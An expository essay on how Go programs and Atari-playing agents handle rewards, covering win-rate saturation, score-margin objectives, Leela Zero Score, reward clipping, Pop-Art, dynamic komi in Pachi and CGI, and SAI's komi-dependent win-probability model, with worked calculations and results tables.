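Players who review their own games with a program face a similar problem. When the program's estimate of a player's chance of winning is already near 0 or 1, a mistake of several points hardly changes it, so a player looking for large drops will miss the mistake. An estimate of the score would show the loss directly. Win rates are more useful in close positions, where each point still changes them noticeably.

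SAI was designed to value points, but Morandin and colleagues turned this feature off for its games against strong human players because their priority was winning. SAI beat the Japanese professional Hayashi Kozo 3–0 on the 9×9 board, but it made some suboptimal moves in its games against humans. The researchers suggest turning the feature back on for teaching, so that the program keeps choosing the best moves even when it is winning.

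## Why programs do not simply maximise the score margin

A program that maximised its expected score margin would account for every point lost to a slack move, however far ahead it was. This would reduce saturation, but the program would also choose some moves that lose games.

### One big win can outweigh several losses

Suppose a program has two moves. Move A wins 90% of the time by 1 point and otherwise loses by 1. Move B wins 40% of the time by 30 points and otherwise loses by 5. (Real Go margins usually end in a half, but whole numbers are easier to follow.) The expected margins are

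A: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8

B: 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 5 = 9

A program that maximises its margin plays B. Over ten such games, it would on average finish 90 points ahead in total but win only four. With A, it would finish 8 points ahead and win nine. B would still have the higher expected margin if its wins were smaller, as long as they were by more than 9.5 points.

Chen (2004) criticised the Go programs of the time because their searches almost always tried to maximise territory. That would be right if the players were gambling at a dollar a point, he argued, but a tournament rewards only the win, so a program should maximise its probability of winning. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* makes the same objection to using the score in AlphaGo Zero's method, because a small chance of a huge win could outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point.

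The objection to maximising the margin applies only when a program is uncertain how the game will end. If it could calculate every line to the end, each move would have one definite margin under best play, and choosing the move with the largest margin would win whenever a win was possible. MCTS, however, averages over many continuations, including some in which one side plays badly, and a few very large margins can dominate the average.

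The failed threats of the previous section cost one point if answered and gain twenty if ignored. A program maximising its expected margin would prefer such a threat to a quiet move if the opponent ignored it in more than 1 in 21 playouts, whatever the score. For a program maximising its win probability, the threshold was 1 in 5 in an even game and 1 in 380 at ten points behind. Switching to the margin would therefore make the program less reckless in a lost position but more reckless in an even one, where a bad move is more likely to change the result.

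As a compromise, one early program divided a move's mean score by the standard deviation of its scores, so a move with more variable results needed a higher mean. When a participant on the GNU Go mailing list asked whether this was equivalent to choosing by win probability, Farnebäck (2006) replied in *MonteGNU. Stat questions* that it is if the scores are normally distributed. He added that this assumption is incorrect, but that he expected the ratio to be meaningful anyway.

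In the example, the better move has the higher ratio. Move A has a standard deviation of 0.6 and a ratio of 1.33, while B has a standard deviation of about 17.1 and a ratio of 0.52. But a normal distribution with B's mean and standard deviation would give a 70% chance of winning, when B's actual chance is 40%. This error can make the program choose the worse move. A third move that wins by 1 point 60% of the time and otherwise loses by 1 has a ratio of only 0.20, so the program would prefer B, even though B wins less often.

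### What the early Go programs compared

Go programmers generally accepted by the late 2000s that win-or-loss rewards worked better than scores. The published evidence for this is surprisingly thin.

*SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* describes the score as "known to be less robust" and cites two papers, one of them a 2006 report on MoGo, then among the strongest Go programs. In another paper on MoGo, *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go*, Wang and Gelly say they back up 0 or 1 instead of the territory score because doing so is "much more robust", but they give no figures. MoGo had ranked first among 142 programs on a 9×9 server since August 2006, so the choice was compatible with strong play, but MoGo also had better simulated games than most of its rivals.

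The other cited paper, *Reinforcement Learning of Local Shape in the Game of Go* (Silver, Sutton and Müller, 2007), describes a program that learned the values of small patterns of stones from a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The experiments varied the set of patterns but not the reward.

*SAI* lists Crazy Stone, the program that introduced MCTS to Go in 2006, among the strong programs that used the binary reward. But Coulom writes in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that the value of a simulation in Crazy Stone was "the score of the game". That version won a tournament against eight other programs. In 100-game matches, it beat Indigo, an older Monte Carlo program, 61% of the time. Against GNU Go, it won 25% of games with 4 minutes per game, 32% with 8 minutes and 36% with 16.

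Crazy Stone switched soon afterwards. Cazenave reports in *Playing the Right Atari* that the version that won the 9×9 tournament at the 2006 Computer Olympiad used the percentage of won simulations. His reimplementation of the program, which used the same measure, won 52% of 100 games against GNU Go. The improvement from 36% to 52% doesn't isolate the effect of the new reward, because Cazenave had also changed the rule for selecting moves and used a different computer and a different amount of thinking time.

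At least one team, however, found that averaging final scores worked better than counting wins. Chaslot, Saito and colleagues (2006) report this for their program, Mango, in *Monte Carlo Strategies for Computer Go*, though they too give no numbers. They mention in a footnote that some programmers used each method and that many factors seemed to affect the choice.

One possible explanation is statistical. A score contains more information than a win or a loss, so a program that averages scores may need fewer playouts to tell two moves apart. Suppose that the simulated scores are normally distributed and that the better move raises all of them by one point. In an even position, a program that counts wins then needs about 1.6 times as many playouts to detect the difference as one that averages scores. If the program leads by one standard deviation of the simulated scores, it needs 2.3 times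 as many, and at two standard deviations 7.6 times. The ratio grows with the lead because the win rate saturates, so the extra point raises it by less, while the average score still rises by a full point.

This advantage would matter most to a program with few playouts. Chaslot and colleagues had time for fewer than 20,000 playouts per evaluation under tournament conditions. But averaging scores only makes estimates of the expected margin more efficient, and the move with the highest expected margin may be the wrong one. A program with more playouts gains less from this efficiency and still has the wrong objective. This could explain why the results differed between programs, though nobody seems to have tested it.

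Programmers later repeated a stronger claim than these early papers support. Several leading programs used win-or-loss rewards, presumably because their developers found that the programs won more games that way, but none of the papers reports match results from a controlled comparison.

### Leela Zero Score

In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) tested more directly what they called the "folklore statement" that AlphaGo's method fails when it learns from the score. The team, most of whom had also worked on SAI, trained Leela Zero on a 9×9 board to predict the final score difference instead of the winner.

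The score difference on this board is a whole number between −81 and 81. The researchers divided it by 81 to fit it to the range from −1 to 1, so that the existing search code needed few changes. The search then averaged expected scores instead of win probabilities. The program never resigned, and it kept playing as long as it might still gain a point, even when passing would have won.

In each training cycle, the program played 2,000 games against itself, and the researchers trained a new network on positions from the recent games. The new network then played 400 games against the best network so far and replaced it if it won at least 55% of them. Pasqualini and colleagues counted wins rather than points in this last step because they wanted a network that was good at winning through maximising the score, so even this experiment did not use the score alone.

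They raised the number of playouts per move from 100 to 400 as the networks improved, and enlarged the network several times when progress stalled. The last enlargement, after about 900,000 self-play games, brought no relevant improvement. They stopped after 1.4 million games, when they reached their preset limit of 40 cycles without a new best network.

The resulting program played competently but had clear weaknesses. It lost 14 of its 15 games against Carlo Metta, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper. It used 400 playouts per move in ten of the games and 20,000 in the other five, and its only win was in one of those five. In several of the games it lost, it had reached a clearly better position than Metta.

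Metta's games show something close to the choice between A and B. In balanced positions, the program repeatedly tried to increase its lead when it could have won narrowly, and it lost by attacking too aggressively. Pasqualini and colleagues call this play "self-delusional" and suggest that the training may directly cause it. The program also seemed to avoid sacrificing a few stones for a better overall result, and it failed to predict such sacrifices by Metta.

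The researchers also tested the best network against four SAI networks of different strengths, apparently playing 200 games against each. They rated the networks on the Elo scale, where a 400-point advantage means odds of ten to one. The last column of the table gives the Elo formula's prediction for a player rated exactly 3,000.

| Approximate rating of the SAI network | Games won by Leela Zero Score | Prediction for a player rated 3,000 |
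|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| 2,500 | 92.5% | 94.7% |
| 3,000 | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| 3,500 | 15.5% | 5.3% |

A rating near 3,000 fits the first three results fairly well, but Leela Zero Score beat the strongest network about three times as often as predicted. Risky play would produce this pattern, because it gives a weaker player more chances to win. However, the ratings are approximate, and in an earlier test the program lost every game to a SAI network also rated 3,500, so the pattern may not mean much.

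The researchers matched 14 networks from different stages of the training against 32 SAI networks, in 207 matches of 20 games each. After the first 200,000 training games, Leela Zero Score stayed about 1,500 Elo points below a SAI run of similar length. Pasqualini and colleagues convert this gap into one expected win for Leela Zero Score in about 5,600 games between the strongest versions. They calculated this figure from the Elo formula, which had already underestimated the program against the network rated 3,500. Even so, the gap is far too large to be explained by errors in the ratings.

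### What the experiment leaves open

Leela Zero Score is good evidence that replacing the reward in an otherwise similar program can make it much weaker. It doesn't show how much of the lost strength came from the new objective and how much from its scaling.

On a full 9×9 board, as on a 19×19 one, a single point going to the other player changes the score margin by two points, which can turn a loss by half a point into a win by 1.5. Because the program divides the margin by 81, its value changes by only 0.025, whereas a win-or-loss value would change from −1 to +1.

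Such a small difference has little influence on the search. Suppose the losing move has a prior of 0.8, the winning move has a prior of 0.2, and the program knows both scores exactly. Under the PUCT rule with KataGo's exploration constant of 1.1, the winning move would need about 2,900 playouts of search to catch up in visits. Leela Zero Score used 400 playouts in its matches against SAI. With win-or-loss values, the winning move would catch up almost immediately.

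A smaller exploration constant would correct for this, but the researchers do not list one among their changes to the program. If they did not reduce it, the search would have followed the network's initial move probabilities too closely in the games where two points mattered. Better tuning might then remove part of the 1,500-point gap.

Training on the score causes a similar problem, because it pushes the network hardest to correct large errors, even those that don't affect the winner. If the network predicts a win by 1.5 points in a game lost by half a point, this adds only about 0.0006 to its squared error. An error of twenty points in a game that is already decided adds a hundred times as much.

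Pasqualini and colleagues mention a related argument, that training on the score can be unstable because a single point can change the winner. But their program improved steadily for hundreds of thousands of games and then stopped improving too early, which fits a poorly directed objective better than an unstable one.

The experiment was also a single training run, and another with the same settings might have ended higher or lower. The settings came largely from programs that learn from wins and losses. SAI differed in more than its reward, since its training included games that started mid-game with an adjusted komi. On a 9×9 board, one fight often decides the whole game, so an overambitious attack may do more damage than on a 19×19 board, where a program can lose one area and recover elsewhere. But a larger board could also make things worse, because the possible margins are much larger.

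The plain margin is still a flawed objective, since the choice between A and B doesn't depend on board size or tuning. But programs can use the score in other ways. KataGo, for example, adds a small, limited reward for the margin to the reward for winning.

### Clipped rewards in Atari games

Pasqualini and colleagues could divide the score by 81 because the board has a fixed size. In many other tasks, nobody knows the largest possible reward in advance, which leads to the second reason for bounding rewards, to keep learning stable.

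A network trained on squared error changes its weights in proportion to the error in its prediction. If rewards are 1 in one game and 1,000 in another, the initial updates will be about a thousand times larger in the second game. A learning rate that suits the first game may make the network's predictions unstable in the second, and a rate low enough for the second may make learning too slow in the first.

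DeepMind's researchers had this problem with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari 2600 video games from the images on the screen. For every action, its network estimated the total reward still to come, giving less weight to later rewards. In *Human-Level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015), they trained DQN separately on 49 games and wanted to use the same settings for all of them, so they clipped the rewards. Any reward above 1 became 1, and any reward below −1 became −1.

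Atari scores change by whole numbers, so the clipped reward shows only whether the score went up or down. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that this could hurt the program's play because the program could no longer tell rewards of different sizes apart.

In *Ms. Pac-Man*, for example, the player earns 10 points for eating a pellet and, after eating a power pellet, can eat the ghosts for 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 points in turn. Clipping reduces each of these rewards to 1. A program that maximises the clipped total therefore prefers a route with five pellets and no ghosts, which gives 5, to a route with four ghosts, which gives 4. In the actual game, the first route earns 50 points and the second earns 3,000.

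Clipping is the most abrupt form of saturation, since the reward is completely flat above 1. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, it changes the goal from getting a high score to collecting as many rewards as possible, whatever their size. In Go, by contrast, a reward of +1 or −1 matches the goal exactly, because the players want to win.

### Pop-Art and compressed scales

Pop-Art, a method that van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues introduced in *Learning Values across Many Orders of Magnitude* (2016), keeps the original rewards and adjusts the scale of the network's predictions instead. During training it tracks the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the totals that the network is learning to predict. The network outputs a normalised number, y, and its actual prediction is

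prediction = σ · y + μ

Errors in y drive the updates, so these errors stay a similar size whether the game awards single points or thousands.

Changing σ would normally spoil what the network has learned. Suppose μ is 0, σ is 10 and the network outputs 2, which stands for 20 points. If the program then discovers larger rewards and σ rises to 100, the same output would stand for 200 points. Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the weights of the network's last layer at the same time, so that the output becomes 0.2 and still stands for 20 points.

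Van Hasselt and colleagues tested Pop-Art on 57 Atari games with Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, and measured the typical size of the updates in each game. Without clipping, the sizes ranged over more than six orders of magnitude in 95% of the games. Clipping the rewards cut the range to almost four orders of magnitude, and Pop-Art cut it to less than two without altering the rewards.

The scores improved much less evenly. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games. The mean difference in normalised score was +34%, but the median was only +0.4%. With unclipped rewards, scores rose greatly in some games and fell in others. One likely reason is that clipping sometimes makes a game easier to learn, because frequent small rewards give quicker feedback than a rare large one.

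The benefit was clearer when one network had to learn all the games together. *Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) measured performance on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%. With clipped rewards, the baseline program reached a median of 59.7% across the 57 games, and adding Pop-Art raised this to 110.7%. With the original rewards, the baseline reached only 0.3% because the games with the largest scores dominated training, while the version with Pop-Art reached 107.0%.

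Pop-Art made it possible to learn from the original rewards, but the median was slightly higher with clipping. Most of the gain over the baseline came from putting the games on a common scale rather than from using the true size of each reward.

Later programs often compressed the scale instead of cutting it off. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, applied the function

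h(x) = sign(x) · (√(|x| + 1) − 1) + 0.01x

to the totals that their network predicted. It grows roughly like a square root at first, and the last term keeps it from becoming too flat for very large values. A total of 10 becomes about 2.4 and a total of 1,600 becomes about 55. The second is still much larger than the first, but by a factor of 23 instead of 160. Before adding a new reward to a prediction, the program converts the prediction back to ordinary points, so rewards of different sizes add up correctly.

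Pohlen and colleagues' program scored above the average human in 40 of 42 games. R2D2, which Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues presented in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2019), used nearly the same compression function and passed the human level in 52 of 57. Neither result isolates the effect of compression, because Pohlen and colleagues also trained on human demonstrations, and R2D2 had a network with memory and far more experience than DQN.

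Compression makes learning more stable, but it may not remove the risk problem in Go. Applying h to the margins in the opening example gives move A an average of about 0.34 and move B about 1.05, so the program still picks B and loses most of its games. Clipping the margins to the range from −1 to 1 gives 0.8 for A and −0.2 for B. The program then picks A, but a win by 1 point again has the same value as a win by 30.

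## Changing the score needed to win: dynamic komi and SAI

A program can keep the win-or-loss objective and still distinguish moves by points if it changes the score it needs to win. If it leads by ten points, it can deduct ten points from its own score at the end of every playout, so that it wins only about half of them. The result is uncertain again, so a move that gives away a point noticeably lowers the share of wins. A program that is ten points behind can add ten points to its score instead.

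In the sigmoid model, deducting c points from a lead of m points changes the win probability to

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b·(m − c)))

When c equals m, p is 50% and the curve is steepest. At b = 0.5, giving up one point of a ten-point lead then lowers p by 12.2 percentage points instead of 0.43, and the program needs about 124 playouts per move instead of 3,650 to detect the difference.

However, the program now maximises its chance of winning by more than c points, which may favour a different move. Take the earlier choice between move A, which wins by 1 point 90% of the time, and move B, which wins by 30 points 40% of the time. A program that deducts two points from its score counts all of A's wins as losses, so it plays B. A program maximising its margin makes the same mistake, but because B's wins are large. With the deduction, a win by 30 counts no more than a win by 3, and the program prefers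 B only because A never reaches the target. A modest, well-chosen target therefore does less harm than an ambitious one.

### Three ways to set the komi

This technique is called dynamic komi. An operator can also change the komi by hand, which Althöfer (2012) discusses in a reply to Baudiš. Baudiš gave his program Pachi three rules for changing the komi automatically. Below, "extra komi" means the points Pachi deducts from its own score, and a negative value means points it adds.

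The simplest rule applies only to handicap games and ignores what is happening on the board. When Pachi plays Black,

extra komi = 7 × number of handicap stones × (1 − move number / 200)

With six handicap stones, Pachi starts with an extra komi of 42 points, or 7 per stone. This falls to 21 at move 100 and to zero at move 200. A handicap stone is worth about 14 points, so the rule cancels only about half of the initial lead. Values from 4 to 14 points per stone gave similar results. Many Faces of Go, a commercial program, used much the same rule.

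The score-based rule looks at the average score of recent playouts, after deducting the current extra komi, and adds a fraction of that average to the extra komi. If Pachi is 20 points ahead on average and has no extra komi yet, the rule raises it to nearly 20, and the next average should be close to zero. The fraction is

rate = 1 / (1 + exp(20·(f − 0.75)))

where f is the share of the board's intersections that have stones on them. The rate is 0.99 when the board is half full, 0.5 when it is three-quarters full and 0.05 when it is nine-tenths full, so the extra komi hardly changes late in the game. (Baudiš's pseudocode has f + 0.75, which would keep the rate close to zero throughout. His description of the rule only makes sense with a minus sign.)

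The value-based rule uses the win rate instead of the score. After each batch of playouts, Pachi does one of three things:

1. If its win rate is below 45%, it lowers the extra komi by one point.
2. If its win rate is above 50%, it raises the extra komi by one point.
3. If its win rate is between the two, it leaves the extra komi alone.

This rule could fail near the end of a game. Suppose the score is settled and Pachi leads by 12.5 points. It wins nearly every playout with an extra komi of 12 and loses nearly every one with 13, so the rule would keep switching between the two. Baudiš therefore added a ratchet. When the win rate falls below 45% while the extra komi is positive, Pachi records that komi and uses only smaller values from then on. The ratchet doesn't apply to negative values, because a program that is behind should keep trying to make the game even again.

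Baudiš was surprised that the best thresholds keep Pachi's estimated win rate slightly below 50%. This estimate now stays roughly constant whatever the position, and the extra komi gives a rough idea of the lead instead.

Both adaptive rules were unstable in the opening, so Pachi used the handicap rule for the first 20 moves. It never gave itself more than 30 points, because with a larger bonus the search would no longer reflect the real game. Once the game was 95% complete, it stopped giving itself points so that it could detect a lost position and resign.

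### What Pachi gained, and the programmers' objection

Pachi with the value-based rule won 54.2% of even games against the unmodified program at 3.6 minutes per game, 55.6% at 10 minutes, 59.4% at 20 and 58.3% at 30. The highest win rate corresponds to an advantage of about 66 Elo points. The gain seems to grow with thinking time, but the trend is uncertain because the margins of error are two to three percentage points.

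Against GNU Go, Pachi won 29.0% of games with the rule and 27.3% without it, a difference well within the margin of error. Baudiš believed, based on his other tests, that the rule gave a small real improvement. The score-based rule did worse: Pachi won only 46% of games with it against unmodified Pachi, possibly because the rule stops adjusting the komi late in the game without returning it to its true value. Pachi may then play the endgame with a target several points off.

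The gains were clearer in handicap games. Against GNU Go, both the simple handicap rule and the value-based rule helped Pachi substantially when it received handicap stones, but only the value-based rule helped when it gave them. The simple rule may not have helped there because it follows a fixed schedule and can't react when the weaker player makes a mistake.

Go players had long suggested dynamic komi, but programmers were sceptical because a false komi makes the values in the search tree inaccurate. Changing the komi during a search distorts them further, because the averages then mix playouts scored with different komi.

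Suppose two moves are equally good and win 90% of playouts at the true komi. The search gives the first move 800 playouts and the second 200. It then raises the komi until both moves win 50%, and gives each another 500 playouts. The first move now averages 74.6% and the second 61.4%, only because the first had a larger share of its playouts before the change.

The distortion fades if the search continues. The first move's higher average attracts more playouts, which pull the average down towards 50%. After another 1,500 playouts, it matches the second move's average. Pachi also changes its komi by only one point at a time, so the jumps in its win rate are usually smaller than this.

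Baudiš found that the mixing did little harm. Pachi played significantly better when it adjusted the komi several times during the search for a single move than when it waited until the next move. He concluded that the search tree handles changes in the evaluation well. His results are fairly convincing evidence against the objection about mixed values. They are weaker evidence about the effects of the false target, because his best rule kept that target within limits and used a ratchet to stop it from rising too far.

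### One network for 41 values of komi

Neural networks made dynamic komi harder at first. In a simulated game, the program can count the board and apply any komi it likes, but a value network like AlphaGo's predicts the winner only for the komi used in its training. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go*, gave their program CGI a network with 41 outputs, one for each komi from −12.5 to 27.5. (They are a different group from Wu, who wrote KataGo.)

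The training data came from 30 million games that CGI played against itself, each continued until the owner of every point was clear. Each game provides all 41 labels. For example, if Black finishes three points ahead on the board, Black wins for every komi below 3 and loses for every komi above it.

In one position that led to this result, the network estimated Black's chance of winning at 59.9% with a komi of 2.5, 51.1% with 4.5, 42.4% with 5.5 and 34.0% with 7.5. The estimate crosses 50% between 4.5 and 5.5, which implies a Black lead of about five points on the board, two more than the actual result.

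The extra labels improved the program even without dynamic komi. CGI won 60.4% of 500 games against a version whose network had only the usual single output. This fits Wu's observation about KataGo that a win or loss alone gives a network little to learn from.

Because CGI has all 41 estimates, it can look for the right komi directly instead of moving one point at a time. If its chance of winning at the true komi is outside the range from 45% to 55%, it finds the nearest komi that would bring the chance into this range and moves part of the way there. In the position above, ignoring the simulated games that CGI also uses, Black has a 34.0% chance at the true komi of 7.5, and the nearest komi that gives at least 45% is 4.5. At move 100, the program moves about 80% of the distance, to a komi of 5.1. By move 250, it would move only about 13%, so the komi returns to its true value as the game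 ends.

Wu and colleagues tested this against an early version of CGI, playing 250 games for each setting at one second per move. In even games, dynamic komi raised the win rate from 80.8% to 83.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The next table shows the results of the handicap games, in which CGI played White and gave Black the handicap stones.

| Handicap stones | No dynamic komi | Value-based, one point at a time | Score-based | Komi from the 41 outputs |
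|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 71.6% | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 46.8% | 58.0% | 57.2% |
| 3 | 30.4% | 30.4% | 38.0% | 41.6% |
| 4 | 10.8% | 9.2% | 22.0% | 18.4% |

Dynamic komi helped most when the handicap was large, as we would expect if saturation was the problem. The gain in the last column is larger than chance would easily explain with three or four stones, but it is less certain with one or two.

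Pachi's best rule, the value-based one, did not help CGI. Wu and colleagues think it adjusted too slowly. Changing the komi by one point has little effect on the win rate of simulated games, so moving one point at a time takes too long to reach a useful value. The score-based rule, which had made Pachi weaker in even games, worked well in CGI's handicap games. This may be partly because CGI's version returns to the true komi late in the game, which Pachi's did not.

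Even a one-point error in the komi can matter. DeepZenGo, whose value network had learned from games with a komi of 7.5, lost to the Chinese professional Mi Yuting in a game with a komi of 6.5. One of its developers then proposed using a komi of 5.5 in the simulated games, so that averaging their results with the network's estimates would correspond to a komi of about 6.5. A one-point error rarely changes the winner, since less than 1% of the human games with a komi of 6.5 that Wu and colleagues collected ended in a half-point win for Black.

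### SAI's win-probability curve

SAI, the program whose sigmoid model appears throughout this account, needs only two outputs instead of 41. For each position, its network estimates two numbers:

- α is the expected lead in points on the board, before komi, for the player whose turn it is.
- β is the steepness of the curve, written b in the earlier calculations.

Let k be the komi from that player's point of view, so it is positive for White and negative for Black. The chance of winning with x bonus points is

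p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(α + k + x)))

Setting x to 0 gives the chance of winning the actual game, and setting it to −10 gives the chance of winning by more than ten points. The expected score margin, called m above, is α + k.

β also shows how sure the network is of the score. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* tested 13 strong networks on a 7×7 position containing a seki, or mutual standoff. Black was 13 points ahead on the board. A network that took White's stones for dead would put the lead at 49 points, while one that took Black's for dead would put it at 5. The networks disagreed widely about α, but their average β was only 0.57, compared with 3.4 in a clearer position. Strong Leela Zero networks, which estimate only the chance of winning, gave answers spread over almost the whole range from 0 to 1, with nothing to mark them as unreliable.

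### Training on games that branch

A single game result can't determine both the lead and the steepness of the curve. If White wins at a komi of 7.5, a small lead with a steep curve explains the win as well as a large lead with a shallow one. SAI's network therefore has to be trained on results at different komi values, preferably from the same position.

CGI gets the labels for other komi values by rescoring one finished game. *SAI* objects that the final scores are reliable only if the program plays perfectly for points. This is a serious problem if the program is trying only to win, because it may make slack moves once it is ahead. A program that finished three points ahead might have finished eight ahead if it had needed eight to win. The labels would then contain the errors that the method is meant to correct.

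SAI instead plays new games with a different komi. On the 9×9 board, Morandin and colleagues used this procedure:

1. The program plays a game against itself from the empty board, with a komi drawn at random from a range that the current network considers plausible.
2. When the game ends, each position in it has a 2% chance of becoming the start of a new game.
3. The new game gets the komi that makes the position even, according to the network's estimate of α.
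4. The program plays it to the end, and the result becomes training data for the positions after the branch.

The lopsided positions come from normal play, whereas starting from an empty board with a komi of 40 would produce strange games. Each branch starts even, so the program has to play well for every point to win it.

Branching also gives training a stronger signal. SAI minimises the squared error between the result z, here 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the estimated win probability p. The correction to α is proportional to (z − p)·β·p(1 − p). When a game is nearly decided, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so the result barely changes α even if the network's score estimate is wrong. At the start of a branch, p is about 0.5, so p(1 − p) is near its maximum.

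The method's first training runs on the 7×7 board produced weaker networks than Leela Zero's method did. Results improved steadily once every position had the same chance of branching. The resulting networks estimated a fair komi of about 9 points for this board, which agrees with the known value. In finished and nearly finished positions, their estimates were typically within half a point of the true margin, although they had learned only from wins and losses.

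### Aiming at several targets at once

When SAI is far ahead, it can average its chance of winning over a range of point deductions. If it used only the deduction that makes the game even, it would be playing to win by that many points and might take unnecessary risks. A parameter λ sets how far the range extends towards an even game, and μ sets where it begins. With both at 0, SAI uses only its chance of winning the actual game. With λ = 1 and μ = 0, the average runs from the actual game to an even one. With both at 1, SAI uses only its chance of winning the even game and tries to win every point.

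The effect is easiest to see in a real position. In one of the 7×7 test positions, White is to move with a komi of 9.5 and is certain to win, but White's two candidate moves lead to different scores. The SAI networks' average estimates were α = 4.8 and β = 1.6. The expected margin is therefore 4.8 + 9.5 = 14.3 points, and

p(0) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.6 × 14.3))

which differs from 1 by about one part in ten billion. Suppose the worse move gives away one point and leaves β unchanged. Its expected margin is 13.3 points, and its win probability is lower by less than one part in a billion. No practical search could tell the moves apart from this.

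Now let λ = 1 and μ = 0. The game would be even if White had to win by 14.3 points, so SAI averages over all values of x from −14.3 to 0. For a move with expected margin m, the average is

[log(1 + exp(1.6·m)) − log(1 + exp(1.6·(m − 14.3)))] / (1.6 × 14.3)

For the better move, m is 14.3 and the average is 0.970. For the worse move, m is 13.3 and the average is 0.922. The difference is now 4.8 percentage points, enough for an ordinary search to notice. The same calculation for other settings gives:

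| λ | μ | Value of the better move | Value of the worse move | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | less than 0.0000001 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 98.7% | 95.5% | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 97.0% | 92.2% | 4.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 50.0% | 16.8% | 33.2 |

In a longer account of the same 9×9 experiments, Morandin and colleagues compare the flat ends of the curve to the "vanishing gradient" problem in neural networks, where the training signal becomes too small to be useful. SAI avoids the flat ends by including targets where the curve is steep.

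SAI sets the range of targets at the current position and uses it for every future position in the search. Otherwise, the search could underestimate how bad a blunder is. Suppose White is winning and the search examines a line in which White blunders and falls behind. If SAI chose a new range there, it would give White bonus points for being behind, and the blunder would look less serious. With the original range, White still has to win by several points, so the blunder looks even worse than it is.

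Raising λ made 13 SAI networks choose the best-scoring move more often in three of the five 7×7 test positions, including the one above. In the other two, they already chose it more than 90% of the time with λ = 0. In one of these, every legal move won, including a pass. The networks probably still chose the best-scoring move there because their initial move probabilities favored it, since a search largely follows those probabilities when it gives all moves similar values.

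### What higher scores cost on the 9×9 board

On the 9×9 board, Morandin and colleagues tested three strong SAI networks against copies of themselves and against weaker networks, with 400 games for each setting. The weakest network, W3, was still better than a strong human amateur. The table gives averages for the three strong networks playing White with a komi of 7.5, which slightly favours White. The margins include only the games those networks won.

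| Setting | Wins against itself | Wins against W3 | Average winning margin against W3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, μ = 0 | 69.2% | 97.2% | 7.5 |
| λ = 0.5, μ = 0 | 61.8% | 96.8% | 12.3 |
| λ = 1, μ = 0 | 57.3% | 96.5% | 16.6 |
| λ = 1, μ = 1 | 43.8% | 80.8% | 31.2 |
| λ = 1, μ = 0, only when ahead | 60.8% | 95.5% | 24.2 |

Against W3, SAI more than doubled its winning margin by averaging from the actual game to an even one, and its win rate fell by less than one percentage point. Aiming only at the even game gained many more points, but SAI lost about one in six of the games it would otherwise have won. Against an equal opponent, even the moderate settings lowered its win rate considerably.

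Much of the drop in strength came from positions where SAI was behind. Playing Black against itself, it won 30.0% of its games with the ordinary objective but only 11.5% with λ = 1 and μ = 0. When it used this setting only while its estimated chance of winning was above 50%, it won 29.3%. SAI awards itself points when it is behind, so it treats a narrow loss almost as a success. This makes little sense against an opponent that is unlikely to give the points back.

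This comparison is better evidence for the method than the earlier blind test because only the objective changed here. In the blind test, SAI also used λ = 1 and μ = 0, and it made slack moves in fewer of its wins than Leela Zero. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.013), but the two programs had different networks.

### Handicaps and human opponents

Because SAI's network learned from many komi values, it can play with a handicap even when λ and μ are both zero. With an even komi, the three strong networks won 97% of their games against W3. They won 94% when they had to make up two extra points, 84% with four, 64% with six and 16% with eight. With a two-stone handicap, which was too much on such a small board, they won only one game.

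Morandin and colleagues also tried awarding SAI bonus points in its calculations when it started far behind W3, as Pachi and CGI do when they give handicap stones. With a two-stone handicap and a komi of 6.5, setting λ to 0.5 raised one network's win rate from below 5% to 12.0% and another's to 22.5%, but did not noticeably change the third's. In less extreme handicap games the effect was inconsistent, and raising λ to 1 never helped further. SAI may have less to gain from bonus points because its training already includes many positions with unusual komi values. The researchers suspect that this training improved its initial move probabilities, but did not test this.

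In May 2019, SAI played the two matches against strong humans with λ and μ set to zero, so the matches tested its network and not its score-seeking settings. One was the match with Hayashi Kozo, and the other was five games against Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur of about professional strength. Each time SAI won, its komi was two points worse in the next game. If it lost, the players swapped colours and kept the same handicap.

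| Game | SAI's colour | Komi | Points against SAI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | 7.5 | 0 | SAI won by 2.5 |
| 2 | White | 5.5 | 2 | SAI won by resignation |
| 3 | White | 3.5 | 4 | SAI won by resignation |
| 4 | White | 1.5 | 6 | Oh won by resignation |
| 5 | Black | 13.5 | 6 | SAI won by 1.5 |

The margin in the first game probably understates the difference in strength. Morandin and colleagues think that SAI began making slack moves at about move 20, and it later won with four fewer points of komi. But the later wins also depended on Oh's mistakes. He missed sequences that would have won him the third game by 1.5 points and the fifth by half a point. Five games are too few to measure the gap precisely, although a win with a six-point handicap at this level on a 9×9 board is impressive.

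### A fair komi for a famous problem

The same idea can train a program to find the best score in a single position. In 2019 the trading firm Jane Street, where KataGo began, used the program on problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many players consider this the hardest Go problem ever composed. The task is to find the best possible result for both sides in a position where huge groups race to capture each other and an early choice can matter a hundred moves later. Before this training, KataGo missed many of the key moves, as did earlier programs.

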